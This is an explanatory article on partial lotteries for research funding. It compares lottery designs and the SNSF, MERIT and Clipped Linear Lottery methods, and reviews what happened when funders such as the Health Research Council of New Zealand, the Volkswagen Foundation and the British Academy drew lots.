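Fang and Casadevall expect a lottery to reduce bias because every applicant who qualifies has the same chance. However, reviewers still decide who qualifies. Justice Everywhere's *Funding Research Randomly* accepts that some bias will remain for this reason, but still prefers a partial lottery because it leaves reviewers less to decide.

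How much bias survives a lottery depends on where the bias enters. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that between 2014 and 2016 Black applicants for NIH's standard grant had a success rate of 10.2 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent for White applicants. The following estimates assume that the gap reflects scores that were lower for Black applicants by a uniform amount, whatever the reason. If NIH had given half its awards to the top-scoring applicants and drawn lots for the rest among the next-ranked applicants, with two applicants for each remaining award, the success rate for Black applicants would have risen only to about 10.6 per cent. If it had drawn lots for all its awards among the highest-scoring applicants, again with two for each award, the rate would have been about 12 per cent.

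A draw would do more to reduce bias that appears only when a panel argues over close cases, because the panel would no longer argue over them. An essay on job applications published with the Prindle Institute's *Rolling the Dice* suggests that bias mostly works this way, reversing a first and second choice more often than it keeps someone off the shortlist. If so, even a draw limited to close cases would help. Funders could test this by checking whether the gap between groups widens between the first scores and the final decisions.

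The same reasoning applies to unconventional research. Avin describes models in which random funding leads scientists to explore more of the possible projects but makes less efficient use of what reviewers already know. Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave the most novel proposals lower scores, so a draw limited to the top-scoring applications would exclude many of them. A funder that wants more unusual work would have to change the criteria reviewers use to decide who qualifies, or set the standard low enough that proposals marked down for their novelty still qualify.

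### What experts know about a project

The philosopher Baptiste Bedessem objects that a lottery discards experts' knowledge. In *Should we fund research randomly?* (2019), he argues that a project's value depends on its links to other methods, questions and practical needs. One of his examples is the work of Beadle and Tatum, who studied how genes relate to enzymes by growing a bread mould on food that lacked certain nutrients. They chose vitamins that the food industry wanted to measure, so their experiments were useful to people with no interest in the genetic question.

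Bedessem uses this view of research against two arguments for lotteries. Some supporters say that reviewers cannot judge truly novel projects. He replies that few projects are so isolated from existing work that nobody could estimate their value. Others say that many projects are equally good, and he answers that they might look less equal if reviewers considered all the ways other people could use them.

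Bedessem may be right that such differences exist, but a funder can act on them only if its reviewers can see them. He doubts that a small panel from one discipline can, because many of the important links run between fields. He would rather have many scientists, and perhaps members of the public, vote on projects. He does not test whether a vote would choose better, and he admits that it could leave rare subjects without money. His argument therefore counts against current panels as well as lotteries. It is strongest against a wide draw, which ignores much of what reviewers have noticed. It is weaker against a narrow draw, because the reviewers have already used their knowledge to decide who wins outright and who drops out.

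### Using the draw as an experiment

A draw would separate the benefit of an award from the panel's skill in picking promising people, because only chance would decide who wins. Barnett (2016), in *Funding by Lottery*, calls such a draw a perfect randomised trial of what funding does for a researcher's career. He and his colleagues were already following applicants to New Zealand's Health Research Council, but warned that collecting enough data might take at least a decade.

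If an award improved some measure of later success by 0.3 standard deviations, a funder would need about 350 people across its draws, half of them winners, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard. With twenty applicants in each draw, that would take about 18 rounds, and with eight, as in the SNSF's fellowship call, it would take 44.

The result would show the award's effect only on the kind of people who enter the draw, not on the strongest applicants, who win outright, or on those whom reviewers reject.

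A wider draw would also provide a better test of review scores. Applicants with better scores are no more likely to win than others in the draw, so funders could check whether higher scorers do better later. This is close to the test that Lindner and Nakamura wanted, at least over the range of scores that the draw covers.

Neither comparison shows whether a lottery picks better winners than a panel. To find out, a programme could fill half its places in the usual way and half by lottery, then compare the two groups. The Prindle Institute essay on job applications proposes this for graduate departments and adds that the teaching staff should not know how each student was admitted, because they might treat the two groups differently.

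### Legitimacy, stigma and feedback

Many funders worry about how a lottery would look. When Barnett's group suggested one to Australian funding agencies, a staff member replied, "It would make it look like we don't know what we're doing." Researchers have doubts too. Roumbanis (2019), who supports lotteries, cites a survey of 4,700 people with experience of reviewing proposals, 78 per cent of whom called peer review the best way to allocate grants. But most proposed lotteries keep peer review, so these respondents would not necessarily oppose one.

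*Rolling the Dice* raises a moral version of this worry. Choosing between projects is the funder's job, and a funder that leaves the last step to chance avoids responsibility for the result. Unsuccessful applicants also have nobody to be angry with. The complaint is fair if the funder could, with reasonable effort, have judged which applications were better. If it could not, a panel that announces a precise ranking takes no more responsibility than one that openly draws lots, and the ranking misleads applicants about why they lost.

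An award won by lot might also carry a stigma. In the worked example with ten outright winners, the ten people drawn from the next twenty have an average merit of 0.56, compared with 0.68 for ranks 11 to 20, who would have won without a draw. An employer would therefore have little reason to think much less of someone who won by lot, and the funder need not say which winners did. Gross and Bergstrom suggest that some loss of prestige could even help, because universities might stop using grants as the main measure of success, and scientists would then waste less effort on them. But it would hurt a young fellow who needs the recognition to get a job.

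Fang and Casadevall think losing a lottery may be easier to bear, because people find bad luck less painful than a judgment that their work was not good enough. For a large research group, though, a run of losses could leave a gap in funding and lead to the loss of staff. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* lists such gaps as a possible drawback. A funder could reduce this risk by giving priority to applicants who qualify several times without winning, which *Research Funding* allows for.

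Under Fang and Casadevall's plan, only applications that failed to qualify would receive written critiques. Applicants who qualified and lost the draw would get none, although some would have liked to improve their proposals before trying elsewhere. The shorter review causes this loss, so a funder could keep the draw and pay for the critiques. A draw can also give applicants more information than they had before. Huxiu's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), a Chinese article on funding lotteries, reports that the British Academy used to give unsuccessful applicants no feedback on its small grants. It can now tell them whether they fell below the quality standard or met it and lost the draw, and some who met the standard have mentioned this when applying to other funders.

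## How a partial lottery sets each applicant's chance

An applicant's chance in a partial lottery depends on who else enters the draw and how many awards are left for it. Funders set both differently, so an application certain to win under one design may have only a 50% chance under another.

### Four designs, one set of applications

In this invented example, eight people apply for three awards, and four reviewers score each application out of 10.

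In a tie-break lottery, the funder follows the ranking and draws lots only when the panel cannot separate applications at the funding line. Here A and B win, and C and D, which have the same average score, draw for the third award. In a threshold lottery, every application that meets a minimum standard enters the draw. If the standard is a score of 6, six applications compete for the three awards. In a lottery with bypass, the best-rated applications win outright and a middle group enters the draw. In this example, A wins outright, and B to F draw for the other two.

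Lottery-first selection puts the draw before the review. Suppose five of the eight people are drawn to submit a full application, and reviewers then fund the best three. The scores in the table are the ones each application would get if reviewers read it.

| Application | Average score | Tie-break lottery | Threshold lottery | Lottery with bypass | Lottery-first selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
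| A | 9.0 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 63% |
| B | 8.0 | 100% | 50% | 40% | 63% |
| C | 7.0 | 50% | 50% | 40% | 59% |
| D | 7.0 | 50% | 50% | 40% | 59% |
| E | 6.5 | 0% | 50% | 40% | 39% |
| F | 6.0 | 0% | 50% | 40% | 18% |
| G | 4.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| H | 3.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Winners' average score | | 8.0 | 7.25 | 7.6 | 7.5 |

The tie-break lottery does not lower the average score of those selected, because C and D have equal scores. The threshold lottery lowers it the most, since A has no better chance than F. Under lottery-first selection, A is still much more likely to be selected than F if both get to apply, but A's overall chance cannot exceed the five in eight chance of getting to apply.

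In practice, the chance of getting through that first draw can be much lower. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* describes the 2024 round of Freiraum, a German programme for new ideas in university teaching. Of 5,792 eligible people who submitted a short outline, 500 were drawn to apply, 461 did so, and reviewers funded 152. Applicants who reached the review stage had about a one in three chance of funding. Before the draw, even someone whose proposal the reviewers were certain to fund had only an 8.6 per cent chance.

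### How much the details matter

Small changes to a lottery with bypass can greatly alter applicants' chances. If the funder in the example let B win outright as well as A, B's chance would rise from 40 to 100 per cent, and the chances of C, D, E and F would each fall from 40 to 25 per cent.

Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024), in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, used computer simulations to compare all the designs except lottery-first selection. Each simulated call had 100 applications, and each application had a reference score, the score its panel would give with unlimited time and knowledge. They calculated the panel's actual score by adding a random error and a bias linked to something irrelevant, such as the applicant's gender, to the reference score. They then converted the actual scores into a limited number of grades, so some applications tied.

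They measured how closely the awards followed the reference scores, how free the awards were of the bias, and how evenly wins were spread when they repeated the selection on the same applications. With half the applications funded, a tie-break lottery scored almost the same as ordinary review on the first two measures and spread the awards slightly more evenly. This is expected, since the two procedures differ only in how they treat applications that tie at the funding line.

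The results of lotteries with bypass varied much more. When the draw decided 10 per cent of the awards, they resembled those of ordinary review. When it decided 90 per cent, they resembled those of a threshold lottery, with less bias but a much weaker link to the reference scores. Several funders use this design, but Feliciani and colleagues found no published explanation of how any of them chose the share to leave to chance.

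The threshold lottery performed much like a lottery without review, largely because the minimum standard was set so low that almost every simulated application must have passed it. When Feliciani and colleagues raised the standard and funded only a quarter of applications, the threshold lottery followed the reference scores markedly better than a lottery without review did. The tie-break lottery also spread awards more evenly than a lottery with bypass that chose 10 per cent of winners at random, probably because many strong applications tied at the funding line.

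The simulations depend on invented error rates and biases, so a funder cannot use them to predict how much merit or fairness to expect. They also count an award as correct if the panel would have made it under ideal conditions, a standard that is not useful if the panel values the wrong things.

### The Swiss method: deciding who is tied

A funder that uses a tie-break lottery must decide which applications are tied. Identical average scores are a poor test, because a single vote can create or break a tie. The SNSF instead uses a statistical model developed by Heyard and colleagues, and treats applications as tied when the model cannot clearly place them above or below the funding line.

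The model splits each panel member's vote into four parts:

vote = overall average + quality of the proposal + member's leniency + random error

The model is hierarchical because it assumes that the proposals' qualities follow a bell curve, and estimates the width of that curve from the votes. This pulls extreme estimates towards the average, especially for proposals with few votes. The model is Bayesian because it gives each proposal a range of possible qualities, with a probability for each, instead of one best estimate.

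The next step is to calculate each proposal's expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each competitor is at least as good. If there are three proposals, the model might give Y a 30 per cent chance of being better than X, and Z a 10 per cent chance of being better than X and a 20 per cent chance of being better than Y. X then has an expected rank of 1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4, Y has 1 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.9, and Z has 1 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.7. An ordinary ranking of 1, 2 and 3 would not show how close X and Y are. If the votes gave no information, all three would have an expected rank of 2.

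The model also gives each expected rank an interval that has a 50 per cent probability of containing the proposal's true rank. If there is money for seven proposals, the seventh-best expected rank is the provisional funding line. The funder supports proposals whose whole interval is better than the line and rejects those whose whole interval is worse. The rest enter a draw for the remaining awards, and each has the same chance.

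Heyard and colleagues tried this method on the proposals that five SNSF panels had discussed for Postdoc.Mobility fellowships in February 2020. The medicine panel had 14 proposals and seven fellowships. The intervals of the proposals ranked sixth to ninth crossed the funding line, so the top five would have been funded and those four would have entered a draw for the last two places. The science and engineering panel would also have drawn two winners from four proposals. The other three panels would have needed no draw. In total, four of the 32 fellowships would have been decided by chance.

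The draws were small partly because Heyard and colleagues used narrow intervals of 50 per cent, which they call a political choice made because lotteries are controversial. If such an interval leaves out 25 per cent at each end, a proposal just outside the draw can still have almost a one in four chance of belonging on the other side of the funding line. Intervals of 95 per cent would be roughly three times as wide and would put many more proposals in the draw.

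Another reason the intervals are probably too narrow is that the model treats panel members' errors as independent, although the members vote after the same discussion. In four SNSF panels that judged project grants in April 2020, the votes had a reliability of 0.82 to 0.85, far above the usual level for reviewers who work alone, presumably in part because of the discussion. The intervals also don't account for how differently another panel might have voted. Some applicants whom the SNSF funds or rejects outright may therefore be no easier to tell apart than those in the draw.

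SNSF's *Guidelines for reviewers and referees* (2025) tell panels that they need not reach a consensus before voting, and describe varied votes as a condition for using the model. Pressure to agree would make the intervals misleadingly narrow. The guidelines also allow the SNSF to fund none of the tied group, so an applicant who seemed to have an even chance of funding may have no chance at all.

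This method mainly corrects for some applicants facing stricter voters than others. Heyard and colleagues simulated 50 proposals with ten reviewers, some of whose votes were missing. Ranking by average score put proposals about 2.1 places from their true rank, and the model reduced this to about 1.9. This modest gain depends on the model describing reviewers' behavior roughly correctly. As the previous section explained, a funder that fully trusted the model would not need a draw to find the best proposals.

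Under the Swiss rule, a larger budget can also lower a proposal's chance of funding. Goldberg and colleagues applied the rule to the SNSF's 2020 project grants and found that increasing the number of awards from 89 to 90 reduced some proposals' chance from 75 to 52 per cent. The extra award moved the funding line, presumably into a larger cluster of overlapping intervals, so those proposals faced more competitors in the draw.

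### MERIT: the best guarantee when scores are doubtful

Goldberg and colleagues designed a lottery called MERIT (Maximin Efficient Randomized Interval Top-k) for funders that can give each application a range of plausible quality but do not trust a model of the review scores. To set the range, a funder could use the lowest and highest reviewer scores, or see how far the average score moves when it leaves out each reviewer in turn. One application counts as clearly better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's.

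MERIT sets the chances that guarantee the highest expected number of correct winners under the least favourable ranking the ranges allow.

The next table adds invented score ranges to the eight applications. The Swiss column applies the SNSF's rule for the draw to these ranges, with the line at 7.0, the third-best score. The SNSF's actual method uses ranges of ranks instead of scores.

| Application | Average score | Plausible range | Swiss rule | MERIT |
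|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 8.7–9.3 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 8.0 | 7.4–8.6 | 100% | 80% |
| C | 7.0 | 6.2–7.8 | 33% | 40% |
| D | 7.0 | 6.2–7.8 | 33% | 40% |
| E | 6.5 | 5.5–7.5 | 33% | 40% |
| F | 6.0 | 5.2–6.8 | 0% | 0% |
| G | 4.0 | 3.2–4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| H | 3.0 | 2.2–3.8 | 0% | 0% |

A is clearly the best, but B's range overlaps those of C, D and E, so the best three might be A, D and E. A funder that chose A, B and C would then have only one correct winner. The Swiss rule would average 1.67 correct winners and MERIT would average 1.8, which is MERIT's lowest average under any ranking consistent with the ranges.

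The earlier lottery with bypass, in which A won outright and B to F had a 40 per cent chance each, also guarantees 1.8. But it sometimes funds F and rejects B, although B's whole range lies above F's. MERIT prevents this with a second rule, which Goldberg and colleagues call ex post validity. An application may win only if every clearly better one also wins. MERIT therefore moves F's 40 per cent chance to B, and the guarantee stays the same.

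A threshold lottery easily breaks the rule. When six applications enter a draw for three awards, there are 20 possible sets of winners, and six of them include F, the weakest, but not A, the strongest. F therefore wins while A loses in 30 per cent of draws. Applicant A could reasonably complain that the funder knew A was better. The funder could answer that it wanted everyone above the standard to have the same chance, for example to limit reviewers' bias, but it could not defend the result as a way of settling close calls.

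MERIT assumes much less about scores than the Swiss model does, so it leaves out some useful information. E gets the same chance as C and D despite its lower average, because MERIT uses only the order of the ranges. If a reviewer had read both C and E and firmly preferred C, there would be no simple way to include that preference in MERIT. MERIT also assumes all awards are the same size.

The choice of method matters more when the ranges overlap more. With the SNSF's data and intervals, the two methods hardly differed. The Swiss rule funded 28.0 per cent of the 353 proposals outright and put 3.7 per cent in the draw, compared with 28.3 and 3.4 per cent for MERIT. The ranges overlapped much more when Goldberg and colleagues simulated choosing which papers accepted by NeurIPS, a large computer-science conference, should receive a long talk. With one way of setting the ranges, every paper in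 the Swiss draw had a 20 per cent chance, while the chances under MERIT ran from 16 to 83 per cent. Across their tests, MERIT selected up to 19 percentage points more of the truly best candidates than the Swiss rule did, with each method judged by its own worst case. MERIT was designed to do well in the worst case, so the result shows the size of its advantage but not whether funders should care about the worst case.

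### The Clipped Linear Lottery: limiting the effect of one review

Any design with sharp boundaries can give one reviewer a great deal of influence, although lotteries are meant to make small differences in score matter less. If one of C's four reviewers had scored it a point higher, C's average would be 7.25. Under the tie-break lottery, its chance would rise from 50 to 100 per cent and D's would drop to zero. If one of F's reviewers had scored it a point lower, F would miss the threshold lottery and lose its 50 per cent chance.

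Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, measured this instability using reviews from two computer-science conferences and the SNSF. They tried every possible one-point change to a single review and recorded the largest effect on a candidate's chance of selection. With a tenth of the candidates selected, the largest change for conference papers was 0.31 or 0.32 under MERIT, depending on the conference, and 0.53 or 0.63 under the Swiss rule. For the Swiss grant proposals, it was 0.47 under MERIT and 0.92 under the Swiss rule.

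These are the worst cases among thousands of possible changes, so a typical change would have a smaller effect. A one-point change is also a fifth of the range of the six-point scale that the SNSF then used. The ranges came from leaving out one reviewer at a time, not from the SNSF's model, so the figure of 0.92 does not describe the SNSF's real procedure. But the underlying problem affects any lottery that sorts applications into groups with different chances.

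The Clipped Linear Lottery makes an applicant's chance rise steadily with the score. The funder multiplies every score by the same number, which sets how steeply chances rise, and then adds or subtracts a second number. It treats any result below 0 as 0 and any result above 1 as 1. It chooses the second number so that the final chances add up to the number of awards.

In the paper's example, four candidates compete for two places, with scores between 0 and 1. The funder doubles each score and subtracts 0.6. The two middle candidates, with scores of 0.4 and 0.7, get chances of 0.2 and 0.8. The weakest candidate's chance is 0 and the strongest's is 1. The four chances add up to 2, the number of places. If they did not, the funder would have to subtract a different number.

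To pick exactly two winners, the funder can lay the candidates' chances end to end along a line of length 2. The candidate with a chance of 0.2 occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.2, the next candidate the stretch from 0.2 to 1, and the strongest the stretch from 1 to 2. The funder picks a random point between 0 and 1, then funds the candidate at that point and the candidate one unit further along. The strongest candidate always wins, along with one of the middle two.

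A moderately steep version might give each of the eight applications a chance equal to its score minus 5.9, divided by 2.5. A would be certain to win, B would have an 84 per cent chance, C and D 44 per cent each, E 24 per cent and F 4 per cent. An extra point from one of C's reviewers would raise its chance only from 44 to 52 per cent, and the chances of B, D, E and F would each fall by two percentage points. A very steep slope would turn the method into a tie-break lottery between C and D, while a flat one would give all eight applicants the same chance.

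A gentler slope makes selection more stable but gives more awards to lower-scored applications. Goldberg and colleagues proved that the Clipped Linear Lottery keeps the resulting loss close to the minimum. If a funder selects 10 per cent of applicants, no equally stable rule that uses average scores can reduce the worst-case loss by more than a tenth, unless the funder demands extreme stability. The loss is measured in review scores, however, so the proof does not show how the lottery affects the quality of the research funded.

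The method also relies on the scoring scale more than MERIT does. It treats the step from 6 to 7 as equal to the step from 7 to 8, and a harsh reviewer still lowers an applicant's chance unless the funder corrects the scores first. But it uses the differences between scores, which carried some information about later citations among the rejected conference papers Wang studied. That pool included clearly weak papers, so score differences could be much less informative among applications near a funding line.

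A funder cannot always have both the stability of the Clipped Linear Lottery and MERIT's rule about clearly better applications. In the example, B has a 16 per cent chance of losing and F a 4 per cent chance of winning, so F might win in a draw that B loses. This conflict disappears if the funder counts one application as clearly better only when the two scores differ by more than 2.5 points. The funder can instead keep its original ranges and adjust the chances to fit them, but then a single review may again have a large effect.

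Goldberg and colleagues suggest MERIT for funders that doubt the scores, and the Clipped Linear Lottery for those mainly worried about the influence of any one review. Both can give entrants unequal chances, which may be harder to explain to applicants than equal ones. In 2024, Feliciani and colleagues knew of no funder that had run a lottery with unequal chances, so the evidence for both methods comes from proofs and simulations.

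## What happened when funders drew lots

Funders that draw lots have mostly given everyone in the draw the same chance, and have used lotteries mainly for small grants. Applicants have generally accepted the draws, and some schemes have attracted more applicants or produced a wider mix of winners. There is hardly any evidence on whether the funded research turned out better or worse than the research a panel would have chosen.

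Few of the results have a proper comparison group. A funder that introduces a draw often changes the application form, the budget or the reviewing at the same time, so comparing figures from before and after cannot isolate the effect of the draw. The table lists the main schemes. *The experimental research funder's handbook* describes the first four in detail. It was produced by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies funding methods with funders.

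| Funder and scheme | Draws | Award | Who enters the draw | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Research Council of New Zealand, Explorer Grants | Since 2013 | NZ$150,000 | Everyone who passes the panel | Yes, for the effect of a grant: winners and losers of the draw |
| Swiss National Science Foundation, Postdoc.Mobility and later all schemes | Since 2019 | About 100,000 francs for an average fellowship | Tied applicants at the funding line | No |
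| Volkswagen Foundation, Experiment! | 2017–2020 | Up to €120,000 | Everyone the jury finds fundable, after it has picked its favourites | Yes, for publications: the jury's picks |
| Austrian Science Fund, 1000 Ideas | Since the 2019 call | Up to €175,000 | Fundable applicants the jury has not already picked | Partly: ordinary grants with different rules |
| British Academy, Small Research Grants | Since 2022 | Up to £10,000 | Everyone who meets the standard | Yes, for who applies: two fellowship schemes |
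| Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education (Germany), Freiraum | Since 2023 | Up to €400,000 | Everyone eligible, before review | Partly: one earlier round with different rules |

### New Zealand: the longest-running draw

The Health Research Council's Explorer Grants pay for untested ideas that might transform a field of health research, and make up about 2 per cent of its spending. The council's figures, published in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020), show that it drew three winners from 17 qualifiers in 2013. Some accounts wrongly date the first draw to 2015.

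Applicants submit a short proposal without their names. In the rounds that Liu and colleagues describe, three panel members each voted yes or no on whether the idea was potentially transformative and viable, and an application qualified if it got at least two yes votes. A spreadsheet then put the qualifying applications in random order, and the council funded them from the top until the money ran out.

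| Year | Applications | Passed the panel | Funded | Chance of winning after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 2014 | 24 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 2015 | 45 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 2016 | 38 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 2017 | 34 | 13 | 11 | 85% |
| 2018 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2019 | 77 | 24 | 15 | 63% |
| All years | 394 | 86 | 56 | 65% |

The panel made most of the decisions. It rejected 78 per cent of the applications, and about two thirds of those that passed won funding. In 2016 and 2018 the council had enough money to fund every qualifier, so the draw did not affect who was funded. The council has also approved draws for two other schemes, but when RoRI wrote its account, it had always had enough money for those schemes not to need them.

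The Health Research Council of New Zealand still puts eligible Explorer Grant applications in random order, according to its *2026 Explorer Grants*. An application now needs a majority vote on three criteria, the third being whether it advances Māori health, and the reviewers no longer meet to discuss borderline cases. The council's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025) add that the council makes the final decisions and considers government priorities, which seems to leave it free to depart from the random order. In August 2026 the University of Auckland announced that seven of its projects had won a total of just over NZ$1 million (*HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas*).

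These draws have produced the randomised trial Barnett had hoped for. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* followed 88 entrants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published papers at 0.95 times the rate of losers (95 per cent credible interval 0.67 to 1.39) and gained citations at 1.06 times the rate (0.79 to 1.43).

Those intervals are too wide to show much about a grant's effect. They are compatible with a fall of a third in a researcher's publications or a rise of more than a third, and they include the 7 per cent increase that Jacob and Lefgren found for NIH project grants. Rounds such as 2016 and 2018 add nothing to the comparison, because nobody lost the draw. The grants also did not cover salaries until 2026, so a small effect would be unsurprising. Because the trial tests only whether a grant helps, it cannot show whether a draw picks better winners than a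 panel.

### Switzerland: draws for ties only

The SNSF began planning its trial in 2018 and held its first draws in the two Postdoc.Mobility calls of 2019. RoRI reports that panels sent only 12 of 296 proposals to a draw, four in February and eight in August. Four proposals won in each draw, so apparently none lost in February.

The SNSF checked the law before it drew lots. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court had ruled in 2012 that decisions by lot were allowed if the procedure was transparent and credible. Staff wrote each proposal's number on a slip of paper and put each slip in an opaque capsule, and a panel member drew the capsules from a bowl on camera. The SNSF tells applicants when a draw has decided their case, and tells those who lost that it would have funded them if it had had more money.

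Research Professional News reported that the SNSF allowed draws in all its schemes after the trial. The SNSF dates that decision to 2021, though RoRI gives 2020 in one passage and 2021 in another.

Draws seem to have remained rare. Marco Bieri, who led the study of the fellowship trial, said in *Using lotteries to allocate research funding* (Trentacosti, 2021) that they affected very few proposals, and RoRI also describes them as rarely used. Since then, the SNSF has started using its statistical model to identify ties. In Goldberg and colleagues' test of the Swiss rule, 3.7 per cent of project proposals entered the draw, close to the 4 per cent in the fellowship trial. The share today is probably similar, although it will vary with the budget and with how much panel members disagree.

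The number of applications did not rise after the SNSF introduced draws, and applicants asked only a few, mostly technical, questions. This is to be expected, since about 96 per cent of them never enter a draw. The SNSF plans to compare the later careers of people who won and lost by lot, but with 12 entrants a year, the fellowship scheme alone would take about 30 years to reach the 350 people needed according to the earlier calculation.

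### Half by jury, half by lot

The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder independent of the carmaker, started Experiment! in 2013 to support risky ideas in science and engineering. Over eight calls, it received 5,051 applications and funded 183. The foundation noticed that women and younger researchers reached the shortlist but seldom won. From 2017, it doubled the number of grants and awarded about half of them by lot.

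The jury first decided which shortlisted applications were fundable, usually between 45 and 85, and chose 15 to 20 of them outright. Staff then drew the same number from all the fundable applications, including the jury's choices, using a bingo set bought online for about 50 dollars. If the jury chose 18 out of 60, for example, staff drew 18 balls from a drum of 60, so each of the other 42 applicants had a 30 per cent chance of being drawn. On average, five or six of the balls would belong to applications the jury had already chosen, and staff did not draw replacements.

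This design allows a comparison between the jury's favourites and applications it considered fundable but did not choose. In *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, published by the foundation, Knoke reports that 60 per cent of projects in each group led to publications. The result fits the evidence that panels struggle to rank good applications, but it is imprecise. The foundation funded 117 projects in the years with a draw, so the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 18 percentage points either way. Whether a project led to any publication is also a crude measure for a scheme that accepted failure in pursuit of a few breakthroughs.

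The evidence on diversity is weaker because it compares different years. Women led one in six funded projects before 2017 and one in four afterwards, which Knoke says matched their share of applicants. The draw probably did not cause the whole increase. If the jury had kept choosing women for one place in six, women would have needed to win at least a third of the places awarded by lot to reach one in four overall. The jury must therefore have started choosing more women too, unless women were much better represented among the fundable applications than among applicants. Women's share of applicants also rose in the last rounds.

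The Volkswagen Foundation closed Experiment! in December 2020, as it usually does with successful programmes once they have served their purpose. It still uses lotteries elsewhere. According to the foundation's *Night Science*, 54 pairs of researchers applied, 32 passed review, and ten of those were drawn by lot in August 2025.

The Austrian Science Fund built a similar draw into its 1000 Ideas programme from the start. In the first call, the jury found 43 applications worth funding and chose 12. The fund's board drew another 12 from the remaining 31, giving each a 39 per cent chance. Jury members also had golden tickets, but nobody used one in the first two rounds. Some reviewers thought the first applications were rather safe for a programme that had asked for bold ideas.

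The consultancy Technopolis has since evaluated the programme with the fund. In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre reports that applicants' earlier citations mattered less for success than in the fund's ordinary project grants, while signs of novelty and interdisciplinary work in their publications mattered more. Vingre attributes these differences to the draw.

A draw can explain the first difference, because chance weakens any link between an applicant's record and the result. It can reduce a penalty that reviewers would otherwise impose on novelty, but it cannot make novelty an advantage, since novel and conventional proposals have the same chance once they are in the draw. 1000 Ideas also hides applicants' names and asks reviewers to look for risky research, and those rules could explain both differences.

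The same problem affects the results of the funded projects. Their citations varied more than those of ordinary grants, and about a quarter of award holders said their projects had not met the original aims. A programme that asks for risky ideas should expect both results, with or without a draw. Comparing the jury's picks with the drawn winners from the same calls would better show the draw's effect.

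### Who applies when funders announce a draw

The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has used a threshold lottery for its Small Research Grants since 2022. Its Fellows check whether each application meets a quality standard, and a draw picks the winners from the 60 per cent or so that pass. The academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (April 2025) announced that the trial would continue until 2028, partly because three years had been too short to learn what the grants produced. The academy had already extended the method to its seed funding for early-career researchers in autumn 2024.

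The clearest change was that more people applied. The academy puts the increase at about 70 per cent, although a rise from around 600 applications to more than 1,100 in the latest round is somewhat larger than that. The mix of applicants also changed.

| Group | Share of applications before | Share of awards before | Share of applications after | Share of awards after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% | 11% | 19% | 17% |
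| Black or Black British | 3% | 2% | 4% | 3% |

Almost all the change in who won came from the change in who applied. Before the reform, Asian researchers' share of awards was 11/13 of their share of applications. At the same ratio, they would have received about 16 per cent of awards afterwards. They received 17 per cent, a difference that rounding could explain. Both groups still had a smaller share of awards than of applications. A draw gives every qualifier the same chance, so any gap too large to be chance must come from the Fellows' decisions about who meets the standard.

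In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) tested whether the draw brought in the new applicants by comparing the small grants with two of the academy's fellowship schemes. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the fellowships from the change in the small grants. If more Asian researchers were simply entering the humanities and social sciences, for example, applications to the fellowships should have changed too. Thomas and colleagues found about 500 additional applicants a year, with an especially large increase among Asian and British Asian researchers.

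This is some of the best evidence that a draw can change who applies, but it does not show why. People may have expected better odds or less bias, or noticed the publicity. The comparison also assumes that small grants and fellowships would otherwise have followed the same trend, although they attract people at different career stages.

The results for institutions are less impressive. Researchers outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, together with independent scholars, received 87 per cent of awards after the reform, up from 85 per cent. The academy reports no corresponding change in applications, so selection may have shifted slightly towards these applicants. But the academy would need about 2,300 awards in each period to distinguish a two-point increase from chance.

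More women also applied for and won funding from the German foundation behind Freiraum after it began holding a lottery before peer review. In *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, Luebber and colleagues compare the foundation's 2023 and 2024 rounds with 2022.

| Round | Women among applicants | Women among those funded |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, first come, first served | 40.8% | 38.0% |
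| 2023, lottery first | 44.7% | 46.6% |
| 2024, lottery first | 45.1% | 47.4% |

The 2022 round is an unusual baseline because the foundation accepted full proposals only until it had 600, which favoured people who could drop other work and write quickly. From 2023, applicants no longer had to rush to apply before a limit was reached, and they needed only a 1,500-character outline to enter the draw. These changes could have attracted more women even if the foundation had not chosen among the outlines by lottery.

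About half of the increase in women among those funded came from the larger share of women applying. The rest arose during selection, where women went from doing slightly worse than men to doing slightly better. A draw that ignores gender does not favour women, so this part must come from luck or from the review. The foundation also added a second academic reviewer to each proposal after 2022. Luebber and colleagues tested only for an increase, and the results for funded women barely reached significance. Under the usual test for a change in either direction, the p-values would be about 0.09, above the 0.05 threshold.

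### Whether anyone saved time

Luebber and colleagues estimate that the 2024 Freiraum round cost applicants, reviewers and staff €4.19 million in working time, or 8.4 per cent of the €50 million on offer. An ordinary call for full proposals would have cost €13.13 million, so the draw cut the cost by 68 per cent.

The ordinary call in this comparison is hypothetical. Luebber and colleagues estimated how many applicants would have submitted a full proposal without a draw by asking them how likely they would have been to do so. Only about 16 per cent of applicants answered, and people easily overestimate how much work they would have done. The direction of the result is still believable, because only 461 people wrote full proposals in a round that more than 6,000 had tried to enter.

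Applicants and their collaborators reported spending almost 11 hours on each short outline and 72 on each full proposal, or roughly 65,000 hours on outlines and 33,000 on full proposals across the 2024 round. If the 600 proposals of 2022 also took 72 hours each, they took about 43,000 hours in total, less than half as much as the 2024 round, though this leaves out people who were still writing when the portal closed in 2022. The draw may therefore have saved a great deal of time compared with an open call, but not compared with the procedure it replaced.

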